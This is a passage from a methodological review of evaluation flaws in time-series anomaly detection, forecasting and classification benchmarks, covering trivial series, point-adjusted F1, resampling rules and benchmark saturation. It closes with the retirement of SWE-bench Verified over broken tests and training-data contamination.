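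Wu and Keogh concluded that most of the series in the anomaly detection benchmarks they examined had at least one of four flaws, and that much of the apparent recent progress might not be real. Many of the new methods were deep neural networks with ten or more settings to adjust.

### Four flaws

Many of the problems are trivial. In about half of the NASA series, the anomaly changes the values by many orders of magnitude, so almost any detector will find it.

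Some series contain far too many anomalies. In three of the NASA series, more than half of the test data is one continuous stretch labelled as anomalous. Many detectors are designed for rare anomalies, and when anomalies are common, the task is closer to ordinary classification.

Some labels look wrong. Numenta's taxi series has five labelled anomalies: the New York marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that stood out as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found only the unlabelled events would score zero, although it might be working very well. The marathon label is also doubtful, because the clocks changed on the same day. Wu and Keogh admit that the people who labelled the four collections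 may have had information that outsiders lack, but they think many of the errors are unmistakable.

Anomalies also tend to come late in a series. Machines often run until they fail, so the recording stops soon after the fault. In Yahoo's real traffic data, the last anomaly is so often near the end that always flagging the final point would have an excellent chance of being right.

### One line of code

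Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if a single line of code in the programming language MATLAB can solve it. The line may use only basic operations, such as taking a mean or the difference between neighbouring points. Their general formula flags point t if

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > u·M + c·S + b

The left side is the size of the jump from the previous point. M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the jumps in a window of k points, so the threshold can rise where the series fluctuates more. The constant u is either 0 or 1, and c and b can take any value. A second version uses signed jumps, so it can flag rises and ignore falls.

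In the simplest case, u and c are both 0 and only b remains. For example, the series (2, 3, 2, 9, 2, 3) has the signed jumps 1, −1, 7, −7 and 1. With b set to 5, the second version flags only the 9.

Wu and Keogh ran a computer search for constants that would solve each of Yahoo's 367 series. The search succeeded on 316, or 86.1%. The success rate was lowest for the series from real traffic, at 44 of 67. Wu and Keogh consider 86.1% competitive with most published results on the Yahoo data, but admit that differences in scoring make the comparison imprecise.

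One objection is that the search chose the constants separately for each series, using the known locations of the anomalies, whereas a working detector has to set its threshold before anyone knows where they are. On Numenta's web forum, in a thread that shares the paper's title, one user raised a similar objection about Numenta's own 58 series, arguing that a fair test would run the same line of code on all of them. The user strongly doubted that any single line would work. Another user, who had dismissed much of the paper, decided that this had been too harsh after watching a talk and exchanging emails with one of its authors.

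Wu and Keogh had partly answered the objection in advance when discussing an example from OMNI. They agreed that every one-liner has a parameter, but said that most detectors have far more and that their own results did not depend much on the parameter's exact value. Wu repeated this argument in the 2024 thesis. It doesn't settle the objection for Yahoo, because researchers using a detector with ten settings are still supposed to choose them without seeing the test labels.

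For many of the series, though, the fitted constant matters less than it seems to. On 193 of the 367, b alone was enough, which is possible only if the jumps at the anomalies are larger than all the other jumps in the series. Ranking the points by jump size would therefore put the anomalies first, without any fitted threshold. The other 123 solved series needed two or three fitted constants and are weaker evidence. It is safer to say that just over half of the Yahoo series are trivial than that 86.1% are.

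### The UCR Anomaly Archive

Wu and Keogh advised researchers to abandon all four collections and built the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive to replace them. They asked hundreds of research groups for data and received nothing, an even worse response than the curators of the classification archive had received. The new archive has 250 series, each with exactly one anomaly. A detector only has to output the anomaly's most likely location, and its score is the share of series on which that location is correct.

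Wu and Keogh often used a second recording to confirm that a series had only one anomaly. One series shows a patient's pulse, and its anomaly is hard to see. An electrocardiogram from the same session contains a single abnormal beat, which confirms where the anomaly is. They inserted other anomalies themselves. In a recording of the right foot of a person with a limp, they replaced one step with a step of the weaker left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers could find the replaced step by eye, so the problem is hard but not impossible.

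Other researchers have adopted the archive. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) reports that older deep detectors score between 19.0 and 27.6 out of 100 on it, and that deep learning can do better than those results suggest.

Liu and Paparrizos (2024) criticize the archive too. In *The Elephant in the Room*, they argue that real recordings usually contain several anomalies but the archive marks only the most prominent one, so a detector that reports another genuine anomaly gets no credit. On their project page, they add that most of the anomalies are artificial. They also disagree with Wu and Keogh about trivial problems, arguing that an easy series is still informative if sophisticated methods fail on it. Their own benchmark, TSB-AD, keeps 228 of the 250 UCR series and 259 of the 367 from Yahoo.

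### A scoring rule that rewards guessing

Good data can still give misleading results under a bad scoring rule. Many papers report an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged points that are anomalous) with recall R (the share of anomalous points that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Researchers often apply point adjustment before scoring a detector. If the detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, it gets credit for the whole stretch. This makes some sense, since an engineer needs only one alarm per fault, but it also makes random guessing look good.

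Suppose a series has 10,000 points, 200 of which form a single anomaly, and a program flags 1% of all points at random. It will flag about two anomalous points and 98 normal ones, so its precision is 2%, its recall is 1% and its F1 is about 0.01. With point adjustment, the two hits count as 200. Recall becomes 100%, precision becomes 200/298, or 67%, and F1 rises to 0.80. The program has an 87% chance of hitting the anomaly at least once, and this chance is higher for longer anomalies.

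Liu and Paparrizos constructed an example in which point adjustment raises the F1 of random scores from 0.12 to 0.73. They also ranked random scores against 32 real detectors by adjusted F1, and the random scores came 26th, ahead of several detectors. They point out that many recent papers on deep learning still use point adjustment.

They recommend a measure called VUS-PR instead. It combines precision and recall at every possible threshold, gives partial credit for flags within a small margin outside a labelled stretch, and averages the results over several margin widths. A perfect detector scores 1, and the random scores in their example get 0.09.

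The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two anomaly detection methods. TimesFM, a forecasting network pretrained on a large collection of series, flags points that differ from its forecasts. On the single-variable series in the TSB-AD benchmark, it has an adjusted F1 of 0.84, while Sub-PCA, a simple statistical method, has 0.56. On another measure, VUS-PR, TimesFM scores 0.30 and Sub-PCA scores 0.42.

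### Deep and simple detectors compared

TSB-AD contains 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Liu and Paparrizos tuned 40 detectors on one part of the collection, then tested them on 350 other series with one variable and 180 with several. The table shows the average VUS-PR of four of these detectors and two more that other researchers tested on the same series in 2026.

| Detector | Kind | One variable | Several variables |
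|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Statistical | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| CNN | Simple neural network | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| TranAD | Transformer | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Anomaly Transformer | Transformer | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| MMPAD (2026) | Distances between windows | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| LEAP (2026) | Transformer and distances | 0.62 | 0.52 |

PCA finds a few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, then scores each new stretch by how much of it those patterns fail to explain. Sub-PCA, the single-variable version, works on short windows of the series and scored highest among single-variable detectors in 2024. On series with several variables, PCA matched the best neural networks. Transformers, which are neural networks built on attention, did much worse, although their inventors had reported excellent results on the older benchmarks.

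The scores also depend heavily on the dataset. TimesFM had the highest score of any detector on the Yahoo series, 0.81, probably because a forecast misses sudden jumps like those in the Yahoo data. On the UCR anomaly series it scored 0.07, and no neural network scored above 0.09, while two simple clustering methods scored 0.38. Researchers who tested only on the Yahoo series could have reported a great success for pretrained networks.

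TSB-AD may have a bias of its own. Liu and Paparrizos turned some recordings with several variables into single-variable series and kept only those on which at least one existing detector did well. This filter removes many bad labels, but it may also remove anomalies that only a new kind of detector could find.

*Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Yeh, 2026) showed that a well-built distance method, MMPAD, could still lead the benchmark's published results. MMPAD compares each window of a series with the other windows and flags those without close matches. If the same anomaly happens twice, the two copies match each other and would be missed, so MMPAD uses the fifth or fifteenth closest match instead of the closest.

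On series with one variable, MMPAD beat Sub-PCA by 0.16 when there was one anomaly but lost by 0.11 when there were several. The one-anomaly rule of the UCR Anomaly Archive therefore seems to suit methods like MMPAD, which Keogh's laboratory helped to develop. MMPAD's lead on series with several variables is less secure than the averages suggest, because CNN, a simple neural network, has a better average rank.

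Later in the year, learned methods moved clearly ahead. In *LEAP*, Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues (2026) explain why so many earlier networks had failed. Those networks were trained to reproduce their input and were expected to reproduce anomalies badly, but a powerful network can learn to copy anything, including anomalies. LEAP hides part of each window and predicts it from the rest, so it can't copy the hidden part. It also measures how far each window is from the normal ones it has seen. LEAP is a Transformer, which suggests that older Transformers did badly because of their training objective rather than their architecture.

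LEAP averages 0.62 on single-variable series, compared with 0.42 for Sub-PCA. It also scores 0.46 on the UCR anomaly series, where the 2024 networks had failed almost completely. But LEAP's inventors ran the comparison, and another new network that compares windows, PaAno, has a median score of 0.93 on the Yahoo series, compared with 0.35 for LEAP. A modified version of PaAno also beats LEAP on four of nine measures, including adjusted F1. LEAP is slow too, taking an average of 93 seconds per single-variable series, compared with four for Sub-PCA.

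Published scores are not always reliable either. Moya-Mota and colleagues reran a detector called KAN-AD on the single-variable series and got a score of 0.37, below the 0.40 to 0.43 that other papers had reported.

### Forecasting with a method from 1951

Researchers have had a similar dispute over forecasting, the task of predicting the next values of a series. Since 2021, they have mostly tested long-range methods on nine datasets, which cover electricity use, the temperature of electrical transformers, road traffic, weather, exchange rates and flu. In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these series are so repetitive that a simple method can forecast them as well as a complicated one. In the weather data, for instance, the temperature follows a cycle of about 141 ten-minute steps, or nearly a day, in both the training and the test period, so a method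 can do well just by continuing that cycle.

They recount that in 2022 Zeng and colleagues tried linear models with a single layer, which forecast each value as a weighted sum of past ones. These models beat the best Transformers of the time on all nine datasets. Saqur and colleagues went back further, to autoregression, which they date to 1951. It predicts the next value from the last p values:

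ŷₜ₊₁ = a + w₁yₜ + w₂yₜ₋₁ + … + wₚyₜ₋ₚ₊₁

To look further ahead, it treats each forecast as if it were a real measurement and repeats the calculation.

The table averages the errors they list for the four datasets of transformer temperatures, at four forecast lengths from 96 to 720 steps. The error is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the true value, so lower is better.

| Method | Year | Average error |
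|---|---|---|
| Autoformer, a Transformer | 2021 | 0.465 |
| DLinear, a single-layer linear model | 2023 | 0.370 |
| CALF, based on a language model | 2025 | 0.365 |
| TimeMixer++, a neural network | 2025 | 0.349 |
| Autoregression | 1951 | 0.337 |
| LLM4TS, based on a language model | 2024 | 0.333 |
| TTM-A, a pretrained network | 2024 | 0.332 |

Autoregression beats both 2025 methods in the table and comes within 2% of the best average. The figures can't support a finer ranking, because Saqur and colleagues took many of them from other papers, and results for the same method can differ greatly. DLinear's average, for example, is 0.370 in its original paper but 0.446 in another team's results. The four datasets also appear to be only two recordings, each at two sampling rates, so like the three pig datasets they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

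Repetition doesn't explain every case. Saqur and colleagues acknowledge that exchange rates have no strong cycle, yet they cite several papers that tried to predict these rates up to two years ahead and compared deep networks only with each other. Repeating the last known value would have beaten all of those networks. The missing baseline is therefore a separate problem that adding less repetitive datasets would not solve.

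### Replies from supporters and reviewers

Some researchers are more hopeful about large models. According to Saqur and colleagues, Jin and colleagues believe that language models have general abilities that carry over to time series, while Andrew Gordon Wilson and collaborators regard these models as powerful compressors of data that might capture the patterns in a series with little or no extra training. Saqur and colleagues find this idea compelling in theory but want to see it confirmed in fair comparisons. They cite an ablation by Tan and colleagues, who removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that accuracy often stayed the same or improved.

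They submitted their own paper to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. The conference rejected it, although two of the three reviewers favoured acceptance. The area chair, who weighs up the reviews, wrote that several of the paper's concerns were already familiar and that it ignored recent large benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval. One of the favourable reviewers noted that classical methods have trouble with many variables or with information from outside the series.

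The March 2026 version recommends GIFT-Eval as a model of open testing, though the paper's own main results still cover only electrical transformer temperatures. Those results are good evidence that the temperature datasets can't be used to distinguish a complicated method from a simple one, but they don't show that autoregression would do as well on sales figures, hospital admissions or other data with sudden changes.

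### How classification differs

The leading classification methods beat the simple baseline, 1-NN DTW. In the 2024 bake-off, HIVE-COTE 2 made less than half as many errors. No deep anomaly detector had a comparable lead over PCA in 2024, and on the transformer data the newest forecasting methods are at best barely better than autoregression.

Wu and Keogh thought classification had made more progress than anomaly detection. They praised classification researchers for explaining which distortions, such as noise or a change of speed, don't affect a method, so that users can tell whether it suits their data.

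Easy problems also seem to be less common in classification. The nearest equivalent of the one-line test is to run ordinary tabular classifiers. Dhariyal and colleagues found that these matched or beat the ROCKET methods on about a fifth of the single-variable datasets they tested.

The archive's baseline error rates may also have helped, because reviewers can easily see whether a new classifier beats them. Reviewers had no such figures for the forecasting papers that compared deep networks only with each other.

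## Which evaluation practices reduce the effect

When the archive's curators released the 128 datasets in 2018, they also gave authors a checklist for testing a new method on them. Dau and colleagues ask five things:

1. Did you test on every dataset? If not, explain why. The method might be slow, for example, or meant only for heartbeats.
2. Did you tune every parameter on the training data alone, and did you run a suitable significance test?
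3. If you credit the gain to a particular property of the method, did you run an ablation? Removing the property should make the results worse, or adding it to an unrelated method should make that method better.
4. Did you share your code when you submitted the paper, instead of promising to share it after acceptance?
5. If you changed the data, for instance by smoothing it or adding noise, did you share the changed data or the code that produces it?

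Testing on every dataset takes only computing time, and it stops authors from cherry-picking. FQT won on 20 of 20 datasets, but on only 19 of 85 when tested on all of them. The exemption for authors with a good reason to leave datasets out is harder to police, because someone who drops the large datasets after seeing poor scores can blame a slow method, just like someone who left them out from the start. Dau and colleagues consider a selection fair if the authors made it before computing any results, but the checklist doesn't require them to prove it. Authors could prove it by publishing a dated plan.

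Shared code has exposed mistakes, such as the SAXVSM parameters that came from the test data. In the archive's briefing document, Dau and colleagues suggest that a smart graduate student should be able to reproduce the results exactly with a day's work. But the code doesn't show how many earlier versions its authors tried and dropped, so sharing it does little to reduce the lucky gains that build up over years of tuning.

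An ablation takes only a few extra runs. On the CBF dataset, one was enough to rule out the usual explanation for why wavelets work well. An ablation can't show whether a gain will hold on other datasets, though.

Authors should report more than accuracy when one class is rare. Gay and Lemaire note that the rarer class makes up 10.6% of the Wafer dataset. A program that always chose the common class would be right 89.4% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. Dau and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and balanced accuracy.

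### Giving the baseline a fair chance

The checklist doesn't include tuning the baseline, although Dau and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that there are at least a dozen ways to improve DTW with very little effort. For example, a researcher can smooth the data, let several neighbours vote, choose the warping window with resampled or synthetic training data, or make DTW ignore mismatched ends.

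Unequal tuning can change which method ranks first. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 tabular datasets, trying the default and 200 random settings for nearly every method. CatBoost, a method built on decision trees, ranked first when each method used its single best setting, but three other methods overtook it when each used an ensemble of several settings. Researchers who ensembled only their own method could therefore make it look better than a rival that would have gained just as much.

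Erickson and colleagues trained about 25 million models in total, using the equivalent of 15 years of computing time. Few authors have access to that much computing, so the team published the results for others to reuse. They also included a reference system that anyone can run in four hours, to show what a practitioner could easily achieve.

### Drawing a Texas sharpshooter plot

The Texas sharpshooter plot, named by Batista and colleagues, shows whether authors could have predicted which problems their method would win on. The name comes from the fallacy of shooting at a barn and then painting the target around the bullet holes. Authors do much the same when they use the test results to find where their method wins and then call it valuable for those problems.

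The researcher first measures the baseline's accuracy on the training set, classifying each series using the others, then tunes the new method on the same set. The new method's training accuracy divided by the baseline's is the predicted gain, with a value above 1 meaning an improvement. The researcher then fixes the settings, runs both methods on the test set and calculates the actual gain in the same way. Each dataset becomes one point on the plot, with predicted gain on one axis and actual gain on the other.

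The table works this out for DTW against Euclidean distance, using the error rates in the briefing document.

| | LargeKitchenAppliances | BeetleFly |
|---|---|---|
| Training series | 375 | 20 |
| Euclidean error, training | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| DTW error, training | 17.3% | 15.0% |
| Predicted gain | 0.827 / 0.616 = 1.34 | 0.850 / 0.550 = 1.55 |
| Euclidean error, test | 50.7% | 25.0% |
| DTW error, test | 20.5% | 30.0% |
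| Actual gain | 0.795 / 0.493 = 1.61 | 0.700 / 0.750 = 0.93 |

On LargeKitchenAppliances, the improvement is larger than the researcher expects. BeetleFly is in the quadrant that should worry a user most, where the training data suggest a large gain but the method does worse than the baseline.

Results like BeetleFly's are rare for DTW. On the first 71 datasets in the curators' list, tuning chose some warping for 50, and the test error fell on 46 of those. The average reduction in error predicted from the training data for those 50 was 10.7 percentage points, and the actual reduction was 8.4. The training data was therefore a good guide to whether warping would help, though the predicted reductions were a little too large.

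The curators' own plot is flawed because its predicted gain for DTW is DTW's training accuracy divided by the Euclidean accuracy on the test set. DTW with a window of zero is Euclidean distance, so a tuned DTW can never do worse than Euclidean distance on the training data. The curators chose their formula because a ratio of training accuracies could therefore never fall below 1, which they considered meaningless. But on Ham, a dataset of food spectra, tuning chose a window of zero, so the two methods are identical, and the formula still gives a predicted gain of 0.853/0.600, or 1.42. Using training accuracies for both methods avoids this error and keeps the test results out of the prediction.

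The plot takes almost no extra work, since the tuning already produces the training accuracies. But it can't show whether researchers redesigned the method after seeing an earlier version of the plot.

### Resampling and its rules

Resampling makes a result depend less on one lucky split. Dau and colleagues give four rules for it. The default split should be the first resample, so that readers can check the result on it against published results. Every method should get the same resamples. The training and test sets should keep their original sizes, and each class should keep its original share.

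Even 100 resamples are not 100 independent tests, because they reuse the same series. On BeetleFly, the standard error of one measured accuracy is about nine points. If any two resamples had a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 of them would reduce it only to

9 × √(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 6.4 points

With independent tests, it would fall to 0.9. Resampling therefore can't make up for a dataset that has only 40 series in total.

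Gay and Lemaire object to keeping the original training and test set sizes when resampling. DiatomSizeReduction has 16 training series and 306 test series, and one of its four classes has a single training example. In SonyAIBORobotSurface1, one class makes up 30% of the 20 training series but 57% of the 601 test series. Resampling can even out the classes, but the training sets stay tiny. Gay and Lemaire suggest ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data each time.

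The size of the training sets can affect how classifiers rank. Gay and Lemaire compared published results for 11 classifiers on the default splits. SNB, an improved version of a simple probabilistic method, ranked third on the ten datasets with at least 1,000 training series but eighth over all 85. Ten datasets are too few to establish SNB's exact rank, but the five-place difference is a good reason to compare classifiers separately on large and small training sets.

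The curators keep training sets small because labelled data are usually expensive. Someone with 20 labelled recordings needs to know what works with 20, and ten-fold cross-validation would give them the wrong answer. Testing each method at several training sizes would serve people with few labelled examples and people with many, but it would take more computing.

### Splitting by bottle, person or date

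Ordinary resampling is wrong when the test set must contain something new, such as the unfamiliar bottle types in EthanolLevel. If a researcher reshuffled the dataset's spectra individually, a classifier could compare a test spectrum with training spectra from the same type of bottle, which an inspector with an unfamiliar bottle couldn't do.

The remedy is to resample whole groups. For EthanolLevel, this means reassigning the 20 bottle types to the training and test sets, keeping all spectra from each type together. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 types into two sets of ten, so a researcher can still average over many splits.

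When the groups are people, there are often far fewer of them. The two GesturePebble datasets, for example, come from only four smartwatch wearers. There are only six ways to choose two of them for training, so resampling cannot show how well the watch would work for the public.

In GesturePebbleZ2, which tests on new people, DTW's advantage over Euclidean distance changed much less than its error rate. DTW's error was more than ten times as high as on the training people, but its predicted gain over Euclidean distance was 1.18 and its actual gain was 1.16. In this case, testing on familiar people would have given a badly misleading error rate but would still have shown which of the two methods was better. A classifier that was better at learning personal habits might lose more of its advantage on new people.

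A researcher who wants a classifier to work for new people should also tune it by holding out one person's training data at a time. Where conditions change, the test data should come from a later date than the training data, as in Hand's study of bank loans. The main obstacle is missing records, since a researcher can't group recordings without knowing whose they are or when they were made.

### Admitting only real prediction problems

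*TabArena* also shows how much data a strict admission policy can exclude. Erickson and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51, fewer than 5%. They admitted only datasets that had been published for a real prediction task, had no irreversible leaks, and contained between 500 and 250,000 training examples. They publish their notes on every dataset and invite challenges, because many of these decisions are matters of judgement.

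They describe their benchmark as living, with version numbers and a team to correct mistakes. While selecting the data, they found that different benchmarks used the same name for datasets that differed in preprocessing, or even in the quantity to predict. The UCR archive had a similar problem. The training and test sets of 14 datasets were accidentally swapped in its 2015 expansion, and the curators corrected this in 2018.

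Stricter admission criteria make a benchmark's tasks more relevant but leave fewer of them. If the UCR archive kept only the 76 datasets that Swelam and colleagues count as real tasks, the standard error of an average across them would rise by about 30%, assuming independent datasets of similar difficulty. Erickson and colleagues accept this loss, but they did not test whether a ranking on their 51 datasets predicts success in practice better than a ranking on the original 1,053.

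Their rules would also need changes for time series. They admitted a dataset only if a random split suited its task, which would exclude EthanolLevel, GesturePebbleZ2 and any problem where the future differs from the past. They plan to add such data later. Their minimum of 500 training examples would remove more than half the datasets in the 2024 bake-off.

A careful choice of datasets doesn't prevent weak claims either. Erickson and colleagues offer a cheaper version of the benchmark with one split per dataset, and they consider a new method worth publishing if it beats the others on at least one dataset. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the 16 existing ones, and luck alone decides the winner on each dataset. Its chance of coming first at least once is

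1 − (16/17)⁵¹ ≈ 95%

This is the "win some, lose some" result that Batista called worthless unless the authors can predict the wins.

### Hidden tests and retirement

Researchers who test language models have faced similar problems on a much larger scale. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading conferences to assess whether their benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that they measure the ability they are supposed to measure. It also provides a checklist for benchmark builders, which, like the UCR curators' list, is voluntary but can help careful authors.

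Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks to find out which kinds keep separating the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when chance could explain the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

and SE is the standard error of the gap. S is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

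That count depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who replaced the number of test questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 questions. The ordinary standard error is 0.44 points, so R is 4.5 and S is practically zero. Treating the 10,000 questions as 100 raises the standard error to 4.4 points and S to 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. The choice affects the order of the benchmarks less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions.

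Benchmarks with hidden test data were about as saturated as public ones. But only four of the 60 had hidden data, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Saturation is also a different problem from inflated scores. The Kaggle contests are good evidence that hidden test sets prevent inflated scores, which they can do even if every model eventually does well on them.

Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Several, including the reasoning test ARC-AGI, could still distinguish between models after years of use. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which complicates the comparison. In the joint analysis, a benchmark's age and test set size had the most consistent links with saturation.

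Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. The 12 UCR datasets on which some method has scored 100%, including GunPoint, are obvious candidates. They can no longer separate the best methods, though they are still useful for catching bugs. Retiring them would make room for harder problems but make later papers harder to compare with earlier ones.

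### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. The benchmark contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Three experts checked each problem before the benchmark's release in August 2024.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a second check found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. Some tests rejected correct solutions because the code didn't use a function name that the instructions never mentioned. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%.

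Some models had also seen answers during training. For some problems, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lowered scores and answers seen in training raised them, so nobody could tell from a score how well a model would do on new code. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

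The replacement had similar faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's 731 public tasks are broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with a final human judgement identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even by the lower count it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, perhaps because some tests accepted incomplete work.

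Outsiders had also found problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the whole set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. Its author reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

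Retiring a benchmark therefore helps only if somebody checks its replacement. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset. For the UCR archive, that could mean publishing scores on Crop with and without the duplicates. But outsiders could audit SWE-Bench Pro's tasks only because they were public. Hiding test data prevents people from tuning models to it but also makes its faults harder to find, so independent reviewers need access to it.

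### Trials in the intended setting

Even a perfect benchmark measures performance on existing data. To find out whether a classifier is useful, researchers have to deploy it in its intended setting and measure what changes. The two bake-offs and the larger collections, MONSTER and Multiverse, compare accuracy on stored recordings, so they can't measure usefulness.

A trial of an alarm for internal bleeding could begin with a silent run, in which the hospital connects the classifier to its monitors but hides the output from staff. This would show how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong, including when a sensor comes loose or a patient rolls over. It would also test the steps the archive leaves out, such as finding events in a continuous stream. The hospital would then switch the alarm on for randomly chosen patients and compare how quickly doctors treated bleeding in patients with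 and without it.

The number of patients depends on the size of the benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

patients with a bleed, where σ is the standard deviation of the time to treatment. If σ is four minutes and the alarm saves two, that is 63 patients in each group. Comparing two alarms that differ by only 0.2 minutes would take about 6,300 in each. A trial can therefore show whether an alarm is better than having none, but it would rarely be practical for separating the top few methods on the archive. For that choice, the hospital would still need tests on recorded data, preferably its own.

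Bleeds are rare, so even 63 cases could take years to collect. The monitors or the patients might change by then, as the economy and the applicants did in Stine's hiring example. A successful trial in one hospital also doesn't guarantee success in another with different equipment. A hospital would have to keep counting missed bleeds and false alarms for as long as it used the classifier.
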